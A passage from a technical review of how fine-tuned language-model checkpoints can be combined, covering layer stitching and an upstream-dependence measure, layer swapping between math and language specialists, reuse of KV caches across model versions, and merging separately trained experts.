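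Δ_base = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_own = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_own − Δ_base

C is the upstream dependence. If C is near zero, the late change works about equally well after either model's early layers. If C is positive, the late change works better after its own model's early layers.

Zhou had both models continue the same prompt and measured Y at the first token where their top choices differed. Y is the logit (the raw score before the softmax) of the descendant's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Adding x to Y multiplies the odds of the descendant's choice over the base model's by eˣ. All four combinations use the descendant's final normalisation and output matrix, and the late layers compute their own keys and values from the hidden states they receive.

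The table compares OpenMath2, a math specialist based on Llama-3.1-8B, with the average over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

| Late layers from | Effect on base state | Effect on own state | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on math prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

The late layers of the instruction-tuned models multiply the odds of their model's preferred token by about 11 after their own early layers, but by only about 2 after the base model's. C was positive in all five of these pairs, from 1.25 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral-7B. The largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, had a C of 1.30, so the dependence isn't limited to small models. OpenMath2 shows no clear sign of it. Its late layers multiply the odds by about 26 after its own early layers and about 31 after the base model's, and the confidence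 interval for its C includes zero.

These values come from places where the two models disagree, and they probably overstate the effect on typical text. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large as at the first one.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou ran the same 1,400 prompts through seven published models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, cutting each model at layer 19 of 32. The prompts covered factual questions, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety.

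| Descendant | C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 |

All seven models have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so neither can explain the spread. The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training run, and C rose at each stage, which may partly reflect the amount of training. In the linear example, C is v·d, so doubling both changes quadruples C. But a large late effect is not enough to produce a large C, as OpenMath2's results on math prompts show.

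As a control, Zhou also trained Llama-3.1-8B further on code or on biomedical text. On the general prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, C for the biomedical model was +0.28, so a model can appear independent of its early layers only because the test prompts don't involve what it learned. Both models also changed little, and their losses in their own domains fell by less than 5%. If C grows roughly with the product of two changes, light training would keep it small whatever the subject.

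### The same answers with a different cue

Published models differ in their data, training methods and length of training, so comparing them can't show what causes the dependence. Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA models that learned the same answers to the same problems. Each answer could be plain, in JSON, in XML or spelled backwards. The prompt requested the format in ordinary language in one version and with a made-up code in the other, such as ::DAX::, which meant nothing to the base model. Every model produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on held-out problems.

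The table gives C for each version, averaged over three training runs.

| Base model | Ordinary instruction | Made-up code | Rise in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.92 | +6.49 | +5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.86 | −0.68 | +4.18 |

C rose in all six comparisons. The weight updates were about the same size in both versions, so their size doesn't explain the rise. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already recognise a request for JSON, whereas fine-tuning must first give a new code its meaning. If it does so in the early layers, late layers that follow base early layers don't receive that meaning, and the problem would be missing information rather than mismatched coordinates.

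The Llama results complicate this account. Llama's average C was still negative with the made-up codes, so the late change worked better after the base model's early layers than after the fine-tuned ones. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned early layers already push the output strongly towards the right answer, which leaves the late layers less to add. C therefore reflects both how much the late layers need the early change and how much the two changes duplicate each other. The experiment shows clearly that the cue affects C, but a low C doesn't prove that the late layers work independently of the early change.

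The size of the rise also depends on how it is scored. Zhou changed the comparison token after finding that the two versions had used different ones in nearly every case. When scored by the logit of the correct token alone, which needs no comparison token, the rise was 4.13 for Llama but only 2.15 for Qwen, and Qwen's confidence interval starts just above zero.

### Why a rotation does not explain it

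C could also be positive because fine-tuning rotated the whole residual stream. If so, rotating the base model's hidden states into the descendant's coordinates would bring C towards zero.

Zhou fitted the best such rotation (the Procrustes solution) on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Averaged over the five instruction-tuned pairs, C was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a single rotation of the residual stream is not the cause. The check is less informative about small changes. The fit depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most, so fine-tuning could have moved one weak but important feature without changing the fitted rotation much.

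C was positive in all five pairs at every depth tested, from 40% of the way through the model to the final layer, so the choice of cut doesn't explain the result either. The average C was highest for a cut at half depth (1.80) and fell to 0.34 when only the final layer was replaced. Fewer replaced layers contain fewer learned changes, so the smaller C near the top doesn't mean the top layers are especially easy to transfer.

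Models that communicate through written text don't need matching internal coordinates. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave each of three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct the others' written reasoning before asking for the answer to an addition problem. Accuracy depended on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning, but hardly on which one read it. This partly supports Pari and colleagues' proposal that models should communicate in language, at least for a task whose intermediate steps are easy to write down.

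### Joining checkpoints at the same depth

*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* tested hybrids that generated translations, summaries, stories and dialogue, whereas Zhou's hybrids only scored single tokens or fixed continuations. Each hybrid combined the lower layers of an aligned model, which is trained to follow human preferences, with the upper layers of its base model, without retraining or rescaling. The researchers tested every possible split, 31 in Llama 2 7B and 27 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task.

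The hybrids worked. As more of the lower layers came from the aligned model, the variety of content generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. In Llama 2, the quality of translations and summaries also generally rose. Every Qwen hybrid beat the aligned Qwen model on quality, but that model was easy to beat because the prompts lacked the chat format, which probably made it perform worse than its base.

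In many tasks, some hybrids varied their wording more than either parent did. This happened at 25 of the 31 splits when Llama 2 wrote stories. A slight mismatch between the two halves could cause this extra variety by making word choices more random. The translations and summaries suggest that randomness isn't the whole explanation, because for nearly every Llama 2 hybrid, no sampling temperature made either parent match both the hybrid's variety of wording and its quality. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the stories, where the extra variety was most common.

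They also reversed the order, putting the base model's layers at the bottom. At most splits, these hybrids produced less varied wording than the first ones, and sometimes less than the aligned model. A hybrid's behaviour therefore depends on which model supplies the early layers, not only on how many layers each model contributes.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, joined the base and fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B and asked them whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The score, d′, measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. It is 0 at chance level and negative if the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. For Apertus, with a cut after layer 8 of 32, the results on textbook summaries were:

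| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

The hybrid in the third row did worse than both of its parents. The fine-tuned upper layers raise d′ by 0.16 after base lower layers and by 0.46 after fine-tuned ones, so C in Zhou's formula is 0.30. This suggests that the fine-tuned upper layers partly make up for harm done by the fine-tuned lower layers and the base model's upper layers don't, which may explain the hybrid's poor result. The estimate is rough because the confidence intervals for the two hybrids extend about 0.2 in each direction.

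Across all cuts, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of their parents. As a control, the same models judged whether factual statements were true, which fine-tuning had barely affected. None of 14 Apertus hybrids and one of 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the parents' range on this task, so stitching doesn't damage every judgment. Laubrock points out that the control was also easier, since the models' accuracy was well above chance. When a model is near chance, even a small disturbance can reorder its answers.

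The problem was hard to see from CKA. Between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, CKA was at least 0.97 at the text positions but fell as low as 0.44 at the position where the model gives its answer. An average over all tokens would have mostly reflected the text positions and hidden the drop.

### When a shared base is not enough

Direct stitching can fail after only a few training steps. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech recognition models on Chinese dialects and saved a checkpoint after each of the first ten updates. They joined every checkpoint to the original model at every layer boundary, in both directions. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, all three models made far more transcription errors within a few updates, though two soon recovered. Hybrids made with checkpoints from the worst point had high error rates, while those made after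 ten updates generally did better. At 10⁻³, the mismatch extended across the whole network, and no group of original layers could restore recognition.

The fine-tuned checkpoints were themselves performing badly when the hybrids failed, so this is partly a test of damaged models rather than incompatible ones. Still, it shows that hybrids of models fine-tuned from the same base don't always work, even after only a few updates. Both the learning rate and the amount of training matter, as in Lee and colleagues' merging experiments.

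### Swapping layers between math and language specialists

Layer swapping is a practical use of same-depth stitching. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried to build a model that could solve math problems in languages with little math training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English math problems and another on general instructions in the target language. They then replaced the first few and last few layers of the math specialist with those of the language specialist.

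The idea came from a test of upstream dependence, although they didn't call it that. The math specialist kept its improvement in math when they reset its first five and last two layers to the base model's values. Its middle layers could therefore work after the base model's early layers, which fits the near-zero C that Zhou later found for OpenMath2.

The table shows the percentage of grade-school math problems that each model solved, averaged over three specialists of each kind and the nine ways of pairing them.

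| Language | Base | Language specialist | Math specialist | Best weight average | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping combined the two skills in Swahili and Telugu, but in Bengali and Japanese the math specialist alone did better than the standard swap. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried averaging the layers next to each join to smooth the transition, but this did not help significantly. They suspected that their specialists had trained too briefly to diverge, and that longer training would make the averaged layers necessary.

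Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with four models in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Average accuracy was 19.0% for the original models, 20.4% after training on both datasets together, and 21.5% after layer swapping. Freezing the layers that the swap would later discard gave only 20.4%. They had expected freezing to give better results, because the remaining layers could not then come to depend on changes in the discarded ones.

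In a related test on English math problems, Bandarkar and Peng trained a whole model and then reset the layers thought to matter mainly for language. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to between 79.8% and 80.0%, so the remaining layers depended very little on the changes the reset removed. They suggest that small fine-tuning changes add up almost linearly, which would keep interactions like C small. But the models started at 78.4%, so training had added less than two points and there was little improvement to lose.

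Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) later used far more training in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens per language. Each specialist learned to reason in its own language, and its average score was 1.9 to 3.5 points below that of a model trained to reason in English on the same questions. Copying layers 13–22 from the English specialist, with no buffer, closed 89% of this gap for French, 83% for German, 60% for Swahili and all of it for Spanish. A slightly shorter block closed 27% for Chinese.

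Direct swaps can therefore work even after long training. But these specialists were an unusually favourable case because they had learned the same skills from translations of the same data. In the middle layers, the weight changes for different languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, so fine-tuning had moved these layers in similar directions. The weight changes for a math specialist and a code specialist may be much less similar.

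### Working output and preserved behaviour

A hybrid that produces good output may still lack the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to add. When Lasbordes and colleagues copied layers 13–22 into the specialist fine-tuned to reason in Chinese, about 60% of its reasoning switched to English partway through. Copying only layers 13–20 kept the reasoning in Chinese. A benchmark that checks only final answers could miss the switch to English.

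Zhou's token predictions show the same thing on a smaller scale. Swapping in an instruction-tuned model's late layers changed the top token almost as often when the early layers came from the base model (48.6% of cases) as when they came from the instruction-tuned model (52.9%). But with base early layers, the swap made the instruction-tuned model's own choice the top token less than half as often (22.3% of cases, compared with 51.3%).

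Fluency is an even weaker test, since all of Laubrock's hybrids had low perplexity, including those that judged authorship worse than either parent. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* warns that its hybrids may have lost some of the aligned model's safety behaviour, because their upper layers come from the base model. Its experiments measured diversity and quality but not whether the hybrids still refused harmful requests.

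## Reading another checkpoint's cached states

Before a language model can answer, it has to fill its KV cache with the keys and values of every prompt token. This first pass, called the prefill, is slow for long prompts. In an example from *DroidSpeak*, reusing a finished cache for a 40,000-token prompt cuts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prefill time from 4 seconds to 0.08.

If another checkpoint has already read the same prompt, the receiving model could skip the prefill by using that checkpoint's cache. This tests compatibility at every layer at once. A direct stitch hands over hidden states at one depth, whereas a 32-layer receiver reads the other model's keys and values at all 32 depths. Let δ be the error in the receiver's hidden state as it enters a layer, compared with what it would have been with the receiver's own cache. To first order, the error on leaving the layer is

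δ_next ≈ J δ + ε

where ε is the new error from reading the foreign cache at this layer, and the matrix J describes how the layer passes on the error it received. Many small errors can therefore build up, even if each layer's cache would do little harm on its own.

### Which layers are sensitive to a foreign cache

*DroidSpeak* tested eight pairs of models, each with a common base model, on question answering, summarisation and code. The pairs were chosen so that the receiver was better at the task than the producer. When the receiver used the producer's whole cache, it still did better than the producer but lost much of its accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the receiver lost more than half of its accuracy in most pairs.

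The team then replaced the cache at one layer at a time. On average, only 11% of layers were sensitive, meaning that replacing their cache lowered the score by more than 10%. The sensitive layers differed between pairs but were largely the same across inputs within a pair. This test adds a single error ε at a time, so it can't measure the combined error from the other 89% of layers.

To recompute keys and values at a sensitive layer, such as layer 16, the receiver needs the hidden state of every prompt token at that depth. Running its own first 15 layers would give up much of the saving, so *DroidSpeak* starts from the producer's hidden states. This is a direct stitch, which adds error. In one pair of models, the sensitive layers were 16–18, 20 and 25–27. Recomputing only those layers takes three stitches, while recomputing everything from 16 to 27 takes one. Recomputing the whole range gave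 a much smaller output error, although it meant recomputing five more layers.

*DroidSpeak* uses 50 HotpotQA examples to choose one continuous block of layers for each pair of models, then uses the same block on other datasets. Prefill became 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with almost no loss of quality. Since the block runs on the producer's hidden states, this result also suggests that its layers have little upstream dependence.

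### Separating new weights from new context

Cached states also depend on the preceding text, so Shi and colleagues designed their benchmark, KVShareArena, to vary that text and the producer's weights separately. In the changed-context tests, the producer processes each document or document section on its own, and the receiver then combines the caches in one prompt.

The next table gives their results for direct reuse with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qasper contains questions about scientific papers. The sibling is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same base model.

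| Context | Producer of the cache | HotpotQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Qwen3-8B itself | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Same | Its base model | 0.484 | 0.353 |
| Same | Its sibling | 0.527 | 0.410 |
| Changed | Qwen3-8B itself | 0.394 | 0.397 |
| Changed | Its base model | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Changed | Its sibling | 0.315 | 0.344 |

With the context unchanged, using another checkpoint's caches lowered the HotpotQA score by 6–13%, a much smaller drop than for most of the model pairs in *DroidSpeak*. One possible reason is that *DroidSpeak* deliberately used caches from models that were worse at the task.

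Changes to the context and to the weights also interact. On both datasets, the base model's cache did more harm than the sibling's when the context stayed the same, but less when it changed. A test that changes the context and the weights together can therefore mislead readers about which checkpoint is more compatible.

Shi and colleagues also tested methods for repairing caches after a change of context. Most lost less than 0.02 F1 on average when another version of the receiver supplied the cache. The main exception was KVPacket, which places a few trained tokens around each cached passage and leaves the model unchanged. Across six pairs of checkpoints and three datasets, it lost quality in 12 of 18 tests. Its answers stayed fluent but got facts wrong, for example by attaching a year to the wrong event.

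KVPacket's tokens were originally trained only on the receiver's own caches. With those tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.447 on HotpotQA when reading its own caches and 0.248 when reading the sibling's. Retraining the tokens on the sibling's caches raised the second score to 0.497, while training them on the base model's caches raised it only to 0.398. The receiver could therefore use the sibling's caches, but the tokens had to be trained for that sibling. Each retraining took about 20 GPU-hours.

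Caches from a separate pretraining run did far more damage. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 the caches of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but, according to them, different pretraining. With only the positions corrected, scores fell by 0.165 to 0.214. On HotpotQA, the receiver's own separately cached passages had raised its score by only about 0.03, so the other model's caches were probably worse than no documents.

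### Retrieval after four model updates

In the most detailed study of direct reuse, *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models their predecessors' caches without translating or recomputing anything. They tested two DeepSeek updates, one update of Z.ai's GLM and one of Qwen.

In Tao and colleagues' main task, the model had to return the value for a given key from a long list of records, each pairing a one-token key with a one-token value. The prompt contained about one record for every 16 tokens, and there were 192 questions at each prompt length. They also measured harmful flips, the share of questions that the updated model answered correctly with its own cache but incorrectly with its predecessor's.

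| Updated model | Parameters | Own cache, 512 tokens | Own cache, 32K | Predecessor's cache, 32K | Predecessor alone, 32K | Harmful flips, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 750 billion | 98.4% | 86.5% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 552 billion | 100% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 284 billion | 95.3% | 25.5% | 31.3% | 55.7% | 26.5% |
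| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 30.5 billion | 87.5% | 55.2% | 13.0% | 0% | 78.3% |

The two largest models could use their predecessors' caches about as well as their own. GLM-5.3's improvement at 32K amounts to eight more correct answers out of 192, so it could be due to chance. V4.1-Flash also did fairly well on much longer prompts, scoring 61.5% at 512K tokens with its predecessor's cache and 66.1% with its own.

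The V4-Flash result shows why average accuracy isn't enough. The older cache improved the score at 32K by correcting 24 answers, but 13 of the 49 answers that the updated model had got right became wrong.

Qwen's predecessor scored zero because it began with thinking-style text and used up its eight-token limit before answering. The updated model still got 80.2% right from the same cache at 512 tokens, so the cache held the information in coordinates the updated model could use. At 32K, reading the cache mostly failed, even though Tao and colleagues had aligned the two versions' position encodings.

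### How much the predictions change

Accuracy misses changes that don't affect the chosen answer. Tao and colleagues therefore also compared the receiver's full next-token probabilities, p with its own cache and q with the foreign one. With m = (p + q)/2, their functional cache divergence is

FCD = (50 / ln 2) [ KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) ]

where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p ln(p/m) over all tokens. The score is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and 100 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with its own cache, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the foreign one. It prefers the same token both times, but the divergence is about 9.

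For the V4-Flash update, the average divergence on the lookup task rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32K. On ordinary web text, it stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at every length. Tao and colleagues suggest that web text offers other clues, such as grammar and nearby words, but the arbitrary values in the lookup task can only come from the cached records. Longer prompts also contain more competing records.

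Part of the rise probably reflects the updated model's own difficulty with long lists. At 32K, the divergence averaged 10 on questions the model answered correctly with both caches, 63 where the foreign cache made a wrong answer right, and 66 where it made a right answer wrong. The divergence therefore shows how much a prediction changed but not whether the answer improved.

Although divergence on web text was low, reusing the foreign cache made the actual next tokens slightly less likely at every length, raising perplexity by about 4–9%.

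### How the error builds up

Tao and colleagues also measured the two parts of the error separately in V4-Flash. At three layers, they replaced the local cache, the incoming hidden state or both, and measured how much the attention output at the answer position changed. The table gives the median squared difference as a percentage of the squared length of the normal output.

| What they replaced | Layer 27 | Layer 37 | Layer 42 |
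|---|---|---|---|
| Local cache only | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Incoming hidden state only | 14.2% | 47.3% | 6.4% |
| Both | 13.9% | 53.0% | 7.7% |

Most of the change came from the hidden state. The comparison is uneven, because the hidden state had already passed through dozens of layers using the other checkpoint's caches, while the other test replaced the cache at only one layer. But it still shows that a late layer can produce the wrong output even when its cached states are nearly right.

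This makes late repairs less effective. In four cases where reuse had made a correct answer wrong, restoring the receiver's own caches in layers 36–42 fixed only one, while restoring the attention outputs of those layers fixed all four. We can't tell from four selected cases how often this happens, but they are consistent with errors accumulating from layer to layer.

### Why a fitted map does not reliably help

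If two caches differ mainly in their coordinates, a linear map should bring them closer together. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, developed such a map for models of different sizes, such as Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. For each attention head of the receiver, let the rows of X be the producer's keys from the layers that predict it best, and the rows of Y the receiver's own keys for the same tokens. After centring both, ridge regression gives

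W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A second map does the same for values. Heo and colleagues remove the rotations of RoPE from the keys before fitting and put them back afterwards, so the map doesn't depend on position.

With these maps, the receiver kept 73–98% of its normal accuracy in four of six pairs, but only 42% and 44% in the other two. How closely the map fitted the keys did not predict how much accuracy the receiver kept. Across 12 transfers, the accuracy kept on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, had a correlation of −0.20 with the fit and 0.57 with the similarity of the resulting attention outputs. Twelve transfers are too few to be sure of either figure.

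The attention formula explains why the fit can mislead. An error e in a key changes the attention score of a query q by

q·e / √n

where n is the length of the key. If the receiver's queries all lie along the first axis, even a large error along the second axis has no effect, while a small one along the first can redirect attention. Like direct matching in stitching, ridge regression gives errors in both directions equal weight. In the two pairs that failed, a small neural network trained on the same objective raised the accuracy kept on HellaSwag from 59% and 68% to above 90%, and its errors fell less often in directions that the queries read.

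Tao and colleagues adapted the linear map to their two DeepSeek updates. The table compares it with direct reuse.

| Update and prompt length | Direct reuse | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 2K | 96.4% | 92.2% |
| V4-Flash, 16K | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| V4-Flash, 32K | 31.3% | 40.1% |
| V4.1-Flash, 256K | 72.4% | 52.6% |
| V4.1-Flash, 512K | 61.5% | 40.1% |

The experiments don't isolate the reason for these mixed results. Successive versions of a model probably share most of their coordinates, so reusing the cache unchanged is a good starting point, and a fitted map adds errors. The maps were also fitted on 1,024-token passages of web text, which are very different from long lists of random records. On V4.1-Flash, the map matched direct reuse up to 8K tokens and fell behind on longer prompts.

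The one clear gain, on V4-Flash at 32K, doesn't show that the map recovered the receiver's own cache, because a perfect map would have reproduced that cache exactly and given the same 25.5% accuracy.

### Why some updates are more compatible

Tao and colleagues suggest that GLM-5.3 and V4.1-Flash did best because they are larger and better at retrieval. Size fits the results fairly well, since the two largest models had the fewest harmful flips and the smallest had by far the most. But four updates from three model families are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

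Strong retrieval could plausibly make a model more tolerant of a foreign cache, because if the correct token is far ahead of the next most likely one, the cache can reduce its lead without changing the answer. In V4-Flash at 4K tokens, reuse typically cut this lead by about one logit, and most correct answers stayed correct. However, at 32K, V4-Flash retrieved less accurately than Qwen when each used its own cache (25.5% versus 55.2%), yet it lost a much smaller share of its correct answers with a foreign cache.

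The amount of post-training may matter more than either. The distance between checkpoints clearly matters over a wide enough range. Some reinforcement learning systems update a model's weights while it is still writing an answer and keep the cache from the older weights. *PipelineRL* (2025) found that keeping the old cache moved the model's predictions only slightly further from those of the updated model than recomputing it did. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the weights in this way made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy. Shi and colleagues' models with different pretraining are at the other extreme, and every repair method they tested did worse on them.

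Tao and colleagues did not measure how far each update moved the weights, so we can't tell from their results whether that distance explains the differences between the four models. A better test would be to save checkpoints throughout one post-training run and give each one's cache to the final model. This would keep the size and architecture fixed.

The quality of the producer is another possible explanation. At 32K, the predecessors of GLM-5.3 and both DeepSeek models were at least as good at the lookup task as their successors, and none of these successors lost accuracy overall by using the older cache. In *DroidSpeak*'s pairs, the producer was always the worse model, and reuse did much more harm. This comparison isn't possible for Qwen because its predecessor never reached an answer.

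### Useful answers and faithful ones

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* that a translated cache doesn't need to match the receiver's own to be useful. When they translated the cache of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for one with 1.5 billion, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 34.5%. A measure of fidelity to the smaller model's original answers would count any such improvement as an error. The gain was eight answers on 116 questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

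The difference was much larger when Tao and colleagues gave V4-Flash's cache to its base model. The base model usually repeated the question and scored 0% on the lookup task with its own cache, but it scored 91.1% with V4-Flash's cache of the same 2K-token prompt. The prompt included an instruction to return only the value, so the cache apparently carried V4-Flash's processing of that instruction as well as the records. This helps when the aim is a correct answer, but a cache can also bring some of the producer's behaviour into a model that would have acted differently.

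On the three ordinary question-answering datasets with longer prompts, V4-Flash-0731 produced its first token about 2 to 5 times sooner when it used its predecessor's cache. F1 fell from 69.3 to 66.3 on HotpotQA and from 61.7 to 54.7 on 2WikiMQA, another test that requires combining facts. On MultiFieldQA, which asks about single documents, the score barely changed (45.9 versus 46.2), but only 41% of the answers were identical.

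Some of those differences came from the system that saves and loads the cache, rather than from the older weights. As a control, Tao and colleagues saved the updated model's own cache and loaded it back through the same system, and only 61% of the MultiFieldQA answers matched in full. Saving and loading also accounted for about one point of the seven-point loss on 2WikiMQA.

Some of the changes affected only where the answer stopped, and others were mistakes. When asked which of two bands was still together, the model answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together" with the older one. Both are correct, but the longer answer lowered F1 from 1.00 to 0.40. In one of the mistakes, the model was asked where a man's father had died, and its answer changed from Washington to St. Louis, which the text connected with the son.

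Checking the first token would miss many of these changes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested direct cache reuse on questions about facts that changed partway through a prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.2% when it used its base model's cache, even though the first token of every answer stayed the same. In the same test, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.9% when it used the older Qwen3.6-27B's cache.

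## Training models so that their outputs can be combined

Training a translator for every pair of layers soon becomes impractical. Five models with 32 layers each have 160 layers in total. If any layer's output may go to any other layer, there are 160 × 159 = 25,440 ordered pairs. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear map for each pair would take about 427 billion weights, more than ten times the total in five 8-billion-parameter models. A sixth model would add another 11,232 pairs. Translating only between corresponding layers of the five models reduces the number of pairs to 640, but that number still grows with the square of the number of models.

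A common format needs fewer maps, 320 in total, because each layer needs only one map into the format and one out of it. Relative representations are one such format, though ordinary pretrained layers can't use them as input. Specialists that needed no translation would be simpler still. Stopping fine-tuning early helps but limits what the specialists learn, and Pari and colleagues found no benefit from mixing in pretraining data. Other designs train the specialists together afterwards, or keep part of the model fixed so that the specialists stay compatible with it.

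### Joining experts with further joint training

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-2 7B separately, on math (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) and Wikipedia (42 billion). They put the MLPs from these three models and the original into one mixture-of-experts model, with a new router at each layer that picks two of the four MLPs for each token. They averaged the other weights, including attention, then trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

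The resulting model averaged 47.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 7B and 44.5 for a single ordinary model trained on the same data. Averaging the specialists' final predictions, with no joint training, gave 43.4. The whole process took 926 GPU-days, 23% of them for the joint stage. A mixture that started from four identical MLPs and used slightly more computation, all of it on joint training, scored 47.3. Training the experts separately therefore made little difference to the final quality, but it let the researchers process more than twice as much data with the same computation.

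Joint training could work by changing the experts or by training the rest of the model to use them unchanged. In a shorter test, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during joint training, and the average score hardly changed (34.7 versus 34.6). This suggests that the experts' outputs were usable without further training of the experts, once the routers and attention layers had adjusted.

However, neither version in that comparison used load balancing, an extra loss term that encourages the router to use all the experts. Without it, the router relied heavily on the math expert and hardly used the code expert, so the code expert's outputs had little chance to conflict with those of the other experts. Adding load balancing raised the score on a coding test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the score on grade-school math from 34.6 to 29.8.

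### Training experts against a frozen model

Joint training requires someone to hold all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving every data owner the same public model with 7 billion parameters. Each owner adds a copy of the public MLP to each layer and trains only these copies and their part of the router, for 50 billion tokens. The public MLPs and the attention weights stay frozen. The combined model has all the owners' MLPs side by side, with their router weights stacked into one matrix.

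As in the mixtures that included the base model, each expert adds its change u, scaled by its router share r, to a common output b, here that of the public MLP. The model that owner A trains computes

y = b + r_A u_A

so A's expert learns a change that works at partial strength on top of a fixed output. After joining, the layer computes b + r_A u_A + r_B u_B. Neither expert has trained with the other's change, so nothing guarantees that the sum will work, but both changes fit the same frozen surroundings.

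The router has a similar problem, because each owner's part of it has learned only to choose between that owner's expert and the public one. Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from every added expert's score to compensate for the extra competition. Without this correction, the average fell from 46.7 to 45.8.

The table gives results for a model with public, math, code and educational-text experts. The average covers eight groups of benchmarks.

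| Model | Average | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Math specialist alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Average of final predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Experts joined without coordinated training | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
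| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The combined model kept all of the math specialist's skill and most of the code specialist's, so it is hard to argue that separately trained experts are incompatible in general. Pari and colleagues also froze the attention weights, but they trained each expert alone. The drop to 38.8 without coordinated training shows how much that difference can matter. However, coordinated training also prepares the router, so the drop may not be due only to incompatible experts.

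The comparison with single specialists may overstate the combined model's advantage because, as *FlexMoRE* (2026) points out, FlexOlmo's evaluation ran each expert without the public expert it had trained alongside. FlexMoRE replaces the added experts with low-rank adapters to make them smaller.

FlexOlmo's main drawback is the extra computation needed to run it. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model. In return, an owner can withdraw an expert without retraining. Removing the news expert from a larger version made it worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

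### When freezing prevents learning

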